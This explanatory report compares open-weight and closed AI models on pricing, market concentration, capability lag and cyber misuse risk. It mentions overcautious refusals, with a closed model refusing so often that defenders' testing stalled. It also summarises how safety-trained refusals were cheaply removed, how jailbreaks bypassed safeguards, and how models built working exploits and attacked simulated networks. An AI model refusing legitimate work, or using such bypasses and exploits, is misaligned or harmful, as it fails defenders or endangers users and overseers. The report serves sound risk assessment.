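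Spending fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of about 71%. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and got far more use than an open Qwen model that cost $0.18 and scored higher on tests of graduate-level science and programming. In a separate comparison that adjusted for price and benchmark scores, open models got 63% to 88% less use than similar closed ones.

Nagle and Yue extended the result to the whole market and estimated $24.8 billion in unclaimed savings for 2025. This figure is much less reliable than the percentage, because OpenRouter handled less than about 1% of the market and its users had already chosen a service that makes switching easy. The estimate also assumes a market of $35.1 billion, which Nagle and Yue projected from a mid-year figure by Menlo Ventures. Menlo's annual report later gave a figure of $12.5 billion for direct access to models. The same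 71% of that total would be about $8.9 billion, though the two totals may cover different buyers.

Nagle and Yue also calculated that if open models had disappeared and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality, total spending would have risen by only 1% to 3.5%, or at most $1.23 billion across the market. Closed developers already sold small, cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, that could do much of the same work. Users could therefore have gained some of the unclaimed savings without using an open model.

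Both calculations hold closed prices fixed, so they leave out any limit that open models place on those prices. Google might charge more for its cheap models if nobody could download a substitute. Nagle and Yue think open models probably do restrain closed prices, but they cannot prove it with their data. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and that new versions often performed better at the same price. Any pressure from open models may therefore lead these companies to offer better models at the same price.

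### Why buyers keep paying

The simplest explanation is that benchmarks miss things buyers care about. A company choosing a model for customer service needs it to answer that company's own questions dependably, which a science test does little to measure. Other explanations are switching costs and buyers' desire for an established supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue list these and several others but cannot tell how much each one matters.

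Some buyers are mistaken. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions sent to a Chinese model running on the organisation's own machines. Others did not know that a better model existed. Better information would help these buyers, but it would not change the choice of a hospital that has good reason to pay for two percentage points of extra reliability.

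Some buyers switched during 2026, but the size of the shift depends on the data source. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes requests from software applications to many models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports Vercel's figure for August. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) covers Menlo Ventures' new survey of nearly 400 American business leaders.

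| Source | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, from Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, from Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, from Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
| Vercel, from Kitson | August 2026 | 56% | no figure |
| Menlo survey, from 财联社 | 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, from OpenRouter | late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% |

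Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". OpenRouter and Vercel attract software developers who switch models easily, while Menlo surveys established businesses and has a stake in Anthropic. Still, the open share of spending on OpenRouter grew about sixfold in little over a year, which suggests that at least some buyers will switch.

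Much of the growth comes from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish a job. They sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. An agent rereads its own work at each step, so small differences in price add up. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November. Some of that fall came from users moving to cheaper models and agents reusing stored text at a steep discount, so closed companies may have cut their prices by much less.

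The leading companies still kept growing. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, according to Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*. OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $50 billion a year, less than the $70 billion in earlier reports. Anthropic's 45% quarterly growth was still fast, but it was down from about 147% the quarter before. Kimi K3 came out at the start of the slower quarter, but a single slowdown at a company of that size could have many causes.

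Anthropic's revenue can rise even under a price ceiling, because the ceiling applies task by task. The company can lose routine work to open models while selling more of the work that only its best models can do. Patience argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price", which fits the formula, but revenue cannot confirm it. A better test would be whether Anthropic charges less for tasks that open models do well than for equally costly tasks that they do badly. Large customers may already get such terms privately. Two of them supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and customers that big could afford to run an open model themselves.

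### What financial markets expected

If open and closed models have different economic effects, investors might react differently to their release. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tested this on 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open. The study measured how interest rates on long-term US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. In theory, these rates rise when investors expect faster growth, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save.

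Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. This difference was the most reliable result. In some tests, Björkegren could not clearly separate the rise around open releases from the general trend in rates.

One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, and another is that companies borrow more to buy hardware for running them. The release dates may also have coincided with unrelated economic news. None of this is direct evidence about Anthropic's or OpenAI's power over prices. The share prices of American AI companies would be a closer test. There are hints that they did worse around open releases, especially in 2023 and 2024, but Björkegren considers those results too noisy to rely on.

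### Is open competition itself concentrated?

Buyers who leave a dominant closed company gain less if one open developer supplies nearly everyone. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, examined this in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They used Hugging Face download records covering 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. To remove some automatic traffic, they counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons, they also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

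Researchers measured the concentration of model downloads with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient accounts for small developers as well as leaders, and runs from 0, when every developer has an equal share, to 1, when a single developer has everything. In 2021 the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index was between about 3,000 and 6,000 on its usual 10,000-point scale, depending on whether downloads were grouped by developer or by country. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration fell steeply after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, as thousands of hobbyists and online groups began publishing their own versions. By 2025, developers outside the top twenty had more than half of downloads.

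Among models created in the year to August 2025, LM Studio's community, which mostly repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. The top ten publishers' shares imply a concentration index of between about 460 and 570, which is very low. But a market with many repackagers can still depend on a few companies for the original models, and Longpre and colleagues warn that DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new period of concentration.

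Downloads are also a weak measure of use. A hosting company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, while a testing program may download the same model every day and never use the answers. Download counts combine chatbots with image generators and small tools for sorting text. Longpre and colleagues nevertheless argue that downloads are the best available record of open-model use and consider OpenRouter's data too narrow.

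The spending figures are very different. 财联社 reports that Moonshot's Kimi models received 61% of what American businesses spent on open models in Menlo's 2026 survey. That share alone adds 3,721 points to the index, more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together added for the whole business market in late 2025. Businesses that already run Kimi can keep it, but their next upgrade depends heavily on whether Moonshot releases another open model.

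### Why companies give models away

All the heavily used models in Nagle and Yue's data came from companies rather than universities, charities or volunteers. Volunteers can write much open-source software in their spare time, but a strong model costs too much to build that way, so whoever pays for one has to expect a return.

Publishing a model rarely brings a quick return. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate the costs and benefits that would explain how much of their models developers chose to publish. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs at the time, so developers must have been counting on later gains. Nvidia can hope to sell more chips and Meta to weaken its rivals, while a newcomer can attract developers and then charge for hosting or for a later model. Chinese developers also have reasons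 related to their home market and government policy.

These motives can change once a model becomes valuable. OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, released the second in stages because of concerns about misuse, and kept the third closed. Björkegren notes that some observers saw a commercial reason, since OpenAI closed its models just as they became useful enough to sell. OpenAI released open weights again in 2025 with gpt-oss but kept its strongest models closed.

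Open models may also depend on the companies they compete with. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that if open developers rely on distillation from closed models, closed companies are paying for part of their research. In that case, if free models kept prices so low that closed companies lost too much revenue, progress on open models would eventually slow too. Interconnects predicts a less dramatic outcome, in which a few companies dominate the frontier and many smaller ones share a larger total income from open models.

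### When a sponsor changes course

Meta did more than any other American company to create the market for open models, and it has changed its policy several times. In February 2023 it announced the first Llama model and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked them within about a week, and Meta at first tried to remove the copies. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. It later reported nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models, and other developers built many new versions of them.

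Meta published no major new version of Llama between April 2025 and the end of that year. Users kept the models they already had, but a model that is no longer updated puts less and less pressure on closed sellers as those sellers' models improve. If the open model in the first example stays at 80% while the closed one rises from 90% to 98%, the ceiling rises from $3 to $4.60. On new kinds of task, the old model may be useless.

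Businesses switched from Llama to other open models. In Menlo's 2026 survey, Llama accounted for 7% of spending on open models and Chinese models for 89%. Open competition survived Meta's pause because other sponsors were already publishing strong models, but American businesses came to depend on Chinese developers.

Outsiders could fine-tune Llama but could not easily build its successor, because that takes training data and a great deal of computing power. Few developers share their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none included the training data information that the strict definition of open-source AI requires.

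In October 2026 Meta tried combining both approaches. It released Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model yet. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, so many more organisations could own the hardware to run it than could for Kimi K3.

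Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either model and that the free one will be good enough for many of the customers Meta hopes will use the paid one. That gives Meta a reason to keep its open models somewhat less capable than its paid ones. If it does, Muse Spark Open and its successors will hold down the price of routine work, but Meta will have the same incentive as Anthropic to charge high prices for more difficult work.

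## How far behind are open models, and why does the lag matter so much?

An open model puts no limit on what a closed company can charge for a task until it can do that task too. This delay, called the lag, is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most measurements from 2026 put the lag between four and ten months, depending on the test. They compare only released models, so the lag behind companies' unreleased models is longer.

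### How to measure the lag

Researchers pick a test and a score, find the first closed model to reach that score, and count the months until an open-weight model does the same:

lag = date of first open model to reach the score − date of first closed model to reach it

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores when it came out on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later.

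The measured lag depends on which score is used for the comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI published the scores used here in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April, so open models took more than eight months to match GPT-5. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's score in November 2025, so K2.6 was only about five months behind when it was released.

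The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops suddenly. It is near its lowest point just after a big open release, so an average over several months is more informative than a measurement taken then.

These measurements also leave out any level that no open model has reached yet, so they show how long past leads lasted and are only a rough guide to how long the current one will last. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the completed measurements would not change.

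The length of the lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's launch or from the release of its weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A customer who only wants a cheaper supplier can switch as soon as the model launches, but for people worried about unsupervised use, the relevant date is the day the weights come out.

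### Four months or seven?

Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

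OpenAI needed eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Uneven progress may explain part of the difference. When a company releases a much better closed model, the gap in points widens that day, but the lag in months does not, because the lag depends on when closed models passed the open model's level. Still, four months looks like the low end of the estimates consistent with the index.

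The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, which extends from below GPT-5's score to above that of GPT-5.4 Pro, a model OpenAI had released only the month before. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, so the gap between two models is better known than either score. Even so, a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag means little.

### The lag in cyberattack skills

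The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most detailed measurements of the lag in a dangerous field. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technically minded novice, while eight normally require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

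The second kind of test is a simulated company network. The main one, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

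Even a short lag can leave a wide gap in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had recorded, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap, but it reached only step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

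In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The newest measurement comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), which describes three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and neither model completed the hardest network. The lag was therefore about four months to K3.1 Pro's launch, or five to the release of its weights. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

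### What the same result costs

AISI also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. A full attempt on the simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the short tasks, AISI compared costs only on those that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
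|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These prices come from tasks that both models always solve, which are the easy ones, so they are weak evidence about difficult work. But they suggest that the usual measurement slightly overstates how far open models lag, because it gives each model the same number of tokens instead of the same amount of money. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, and where failures are partly bad luck, those extra attempts would make up some of the lag.

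Costs stayed low as the open models improved. Each successful attack on a simulated network cost about $42 with K3.1 Pro, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

### Why the estimates differ

Open models are further behind closed ones on long tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gives a lag of four months on a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The lag was as much as eight months on tests by the non-profit METR, which measure how long a task a model can complete. AISI suggests that developers who are behind may train harder for well-known benchmarks, or that open models may really struggle more with long tasks.

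In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark interprets the same pattern as a sign that open models can look strong while generalising less well to unfamiliar problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells the closed models in question, but independent evidence supports his view. Across 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, open models were about four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Private questions are harder to prepare for, as is a customer's own work, so the longer lag is the better guide for most buyers.

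The private tests may overstate the lag somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often run the open models through other hosts instead of the Chinese developers' own services. If a host sets a model up badly, the model scores lower, and the problem is hard to detect from outside.

Easy tests have the opposite effect, because when two models both get nearly every question right, their scores can hide a large difference in ability. Epoch AI found that early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview had this problem, and harder tests later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Replacing old tests with new ones solves the problem but makes it harder to compare one year with another. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set of benchmarks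 can measure the gap across all eras.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the group's earlier and later findings, including one from a test in which models look at photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Together with the AISI results, they give this record:

| Date | Test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index | about 3 | Epoch AI |
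| Models to October 2025 | General index | 4 | AISI |
| Models to October 2025 | Long tasks | up to 8 | AISI |
| May 2026 | General index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| December 2026 | Cyber, new networks | about 5 | AISI |

The lag has not followed a steady trend. It narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Since then, general estimates of the lag have stayed about level or risen slightly. The clearest narrowing was in cyber, between 2025 and the middle of 2026, but it had stopped by the end of that year. These estimates give governments little reason to expect that open models will catch up completely or drop out of the race.

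The lag is longer for people with ordinary equipment. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A home computer can therefore soon run a model as capable as one that first needed a rack of expensive chips, and authorities would find the smaller model much harder to track.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers test and use their models before they release them, and they release some only to chosen partners. If a company has a model for three months before selling it, and an open model matches it five months after that, the company has had that capability for eight months before outsiders could get it from an open model. In general:

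lag behind the true frontier = lag behind released models + time the company held the model back

The longer figure matters most for concentrated power, because buyers can compare only the models on sale, while the developer can use its best one to write software, find security flaws or design the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress at Anthropic, judged by its public models alone, could look like a single jump in ability with Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included.

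Those data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal test scores, computing use and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

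Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it believes rivals could still copy some of what it has learned.

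### Can open models keep up?

If AI now does much of the research, the company with the best unreleased model has an advantage that nobody else can buy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how large that advantage might be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from using more compute and from finding better methods, and AI research assistants mainly speed up the methods. To double overall progress, Cotra reckons, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding a better method takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance,

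research output = √(researchers' work × compute for experiments)

If compute stays the same, tripling output takes nine times as much work, which gives a range of four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelve times. Both numbers are rough, and the calculation would change a lot if experiments mattered more than researchers' work.

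The effect on the lag depends on how fast each side improves. Suppose that closed models gain r_c points a year and open models gain r_o. In one month, an open model covers the distance that closed models covered in r_o ÷ r_c months, so each month the lag changes by

1 − r_o ÷ r_c

If closed models double their pace and open models keep to the old one, the lag stays the same at first, while open models work through the levels that closed models reached before they sped up. It then grows by half a month every month, so a five-month lag becomes eleven months after a year of growth.

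METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, so open models five months behind would have reached that point around March 2026. If they had kept their old pace, the lag would have grown by about four months by November. AISI found no such growth in cyber, which suggests that either open developers have sped up too or Anthropic's doubling overstates the pace of the closed frontier as a whole. With the lower figure of 1.4, the lag would have grown by only about two months, which AISI could easily miss.

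To keep up, open developers can use their own models and released closed ones for research, learn from published work, and use distillation. But they can't use Anthropic's or OpenAI's best internal models, and a chip shortage holds back the Chinese developers who lead the field. The lag could start to grow if the advantage from those internal models compounds. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

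At the new speed, a constant lag would also leave open models further behind in quality. When closed models gain 14 points a year, a five-month lag is a gap of about 6 points. At 28 points a year, it is about 12. The closed seller can then charge more for its larger lead, even though open models take no longer to catch up.

### One number, two effects

In the earlier pricing example, a fairly reliable open model lowered the maximum price a closed seller could charge for a $20 task from $18 to $3. A seller with a million such tasks a month and no closed competitor could earn up to $15 million more each month until the open model arrives. That adds up to as much as $150 million over a ten-month lag, or $75 million if the lag is five months.

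The same ten months are also the time that defenders have to get ready. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find and exploit a new kind of software flaw. Its developer can give trusted defenders access first, but their head start ends once an open model has the same skill. If the defenders start work on the day the closed model appears,

months exposed = preparation time − lag

or zero if the lag is longer. Defenders who need nine months are ready in time when the lag is ten. If it falls to five, they are exposed for four months.

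| Preparation needed | Exposed with a 10-month lag | Exposed with a 5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 9 months | 0 months | 4 months |
| 24 months | 14 months | 19 months |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) considered the defenders' head start over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, they reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. But Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of an open rival, and Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. Defenders may therefore have had a little longer than the roughly five months that Fasano and colleagues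 describe.

Even five months may overstate the time that most defenders had. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair and every affected organisation has to install it. A hospital outside Anthropic's programme could not start until it heard about the problem. If that took two months, the hospital had three months left, and if installing the repair took nine, it would be exposed for six. A developer can give defenders more time by letting them use a model before releasing it.

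A shorter lag always costs closed companies money, but it harms defenders only when it falls below the time they need to prepare. If a defender needs nine months, cutting the lag from twelve months to ten does no harm, but each month cut below nine adds a month of exposure. Today's lag in cyber is roughly five months, which is enough for a company that can repair its software in a few weeks but not for an organisation that has to replace old equipment. In biology, where a vaccine can take years, no lag anyone has measured would be long enough. Governments can reduce the exposure without giving closed companies a longer lead by helping the slowest defenders prepare faster.

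## What harm becomes possible when capable models run without supervision?

The harm added by an unsupervised open model depends on what attackers could already do without it. The evidence on this is much better for computer security than for biology.

### What a developer gives up

The provider of a closed model can monitor requests, ban abusive users, fix safeguards that fail and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The company banned the accounts and warned the targets. This limited the damage, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded.

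Closed models fail too, so it matters whether a model can be repaired after release. The research non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that work on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it should refuse. Google can fix Gemini for every user at once, but if Z.ai publishes a better version of its GLM models, anyone can keep using the old one.

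Some supervision remains when weights are public, because most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 rent it from a hosting company, which can keep logs and ban customers. But hosts may not notice much misuse. When Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 in an experiment to build attacks on a web browser, neither Z.ai nor any other provider stopped them. An organisation that runs the model itself has to do its own logging, monitoring and enforcement, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A hospital can supervise its staff this way, but a criminal gang has no reason to restrict what its members do with the model.

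### Refusals that users can remove

Removing the refusals trained into an open-weight model is cheap. In an independent safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 2026, Yong and colleagues cut the model's refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5% for less than $500 of computing. Tests of an open model's refusals therefore show only how the unaltered model responds.

Even unaltered models refuse less than their responses to openly malicious requests suggest. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a US government testing body, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. But it never refused when asked to build exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, in ten tasks that stated no bad purpose.

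Security researchers build exploits for good reasons, so an innocent-looking request gives a model little evidence of whether the user means harm. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test. Such frequent refusals would also hinder defenders with the same questions, as Hugging Face's staff found in July.

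Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the newer GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, but the exact percentage matters little if users can remove the refusals altogether.

### The marginal-risk test

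In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the important quantity is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, the internet and other tools. Their framework amounts to six questions:

1. Who might misuse the model, against whom, and how?
2. How much of this harm would happen without open models?
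3. How well do existing defences deal with it?
4. What evidence shows that open models add to the harm?
5. How easily could people defend against the addition?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. Studies often showed that a model could produce something dangerous without checking whether a search engine could also provide it. They thought the evidence was too thin to establish a marginal risk in either cyber or biology. Models have improved enormously since then, so their conclusions are now more dated than the questions they asked.

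### What government testers found in cyber

Criminals and states already break into computers without open models, and some use closed models. An open model adds to the harm if it lets less skilled people attack, makes attacks cheaper, or removes the risk that a provider will notice the misuse.

The UK and US governments jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs website code in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets the flawed software and the official fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets attackers run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

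K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, the UK's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

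One success in ten gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and had an attack route deliberately built in.

For an attacker nobody is watching, though, even a low success rate can be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

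1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance. Now suppose a closed model succeeds 65% of the time, but its provider stops a fraction d of attempts before they finish and bans the attacker for good. The chance of ever succeeding is

(1 − d)p ÷ [1 − (1 − d)(1 − p)]

If the provider stops nine attempts in ten, the attacker's chance of success with the provider's model is about 7%, so the weaker open model is much more useful to the attacker. If the provider stops only half, the chance rises to 39%, and it is higher still for an attacker who can open new accounts. Real targets may also notice failed attacks, which would limit retries with either kind of model.

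CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on ExploitBench and on hard security puzzles:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The testers used versions of the American models without the providers' outer layer of safeguards, so the scores measure what the models can do and overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the closed ones. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% here and 24% two weeks later in the joint assessment of K3, which suggests differences of a few points mean little.

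Both assessments no longer reflect what attackers can download, because the weights of the stronger K3.1 Pro have been public since November. K3's failure to take full control of its targets in July doesn't show that K3.1 Pro would also fail.

### Attacks built from unshipped repairs

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, often publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. During this "patch gap", the fix can reveal the flaw to anyone able to work backwards from it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could work backwards from these fixes in time to attack real versions of Firefox.

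The Epoch AI team simulated offline the situation an unsophisticated hacker would face, giving GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of the target software came out. The model had up to 48 hours per version to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest success took 12 hours, and each cost about $1,000 in computing.

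Someone starting from scratch would probably pay more. The team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building the offline environment. It spent about as much on Chrome without success, although a better setup or a stronger open model might do better. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the team reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

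This is the best available evidence of marginal risk in cybersecurity, because there is a closed model to compare with. Anthropic had already shown that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox repairs, but only selected partners could use that model. Other attackers needed considerable skill and time until GLM-5.3 made the same kind of attack available to anyone with a modest budget. The two models' success rates are not comparable, because Anthropic counted individual repairs and Epoch AI counted browser versions, each of which may contain several repairs.

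People can defend against it fairly easily, at least for Firefox. A user is exposed for

days exposed = days until the update arrives − days needed to build the exploit

The median gap for the repairs Anthropic studied was 19 days, so an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has 17 left to use it. If updates arrived within a week, the attacker would have five. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping repairs faster and keeping them private until they are ready. Neither measure requires restricting GLM-5.3. But while Firefox updates itself automatically, businesses often take weeks or months to repair the software they depend on, so an exploit built in two days can endanger them for much longer.

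### Misuse on record

Evidence of real attacks with open-weight models is much thinner than the test results. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that soon after GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to make the model help them. That shows interest, but not that anyone carried out an attack.

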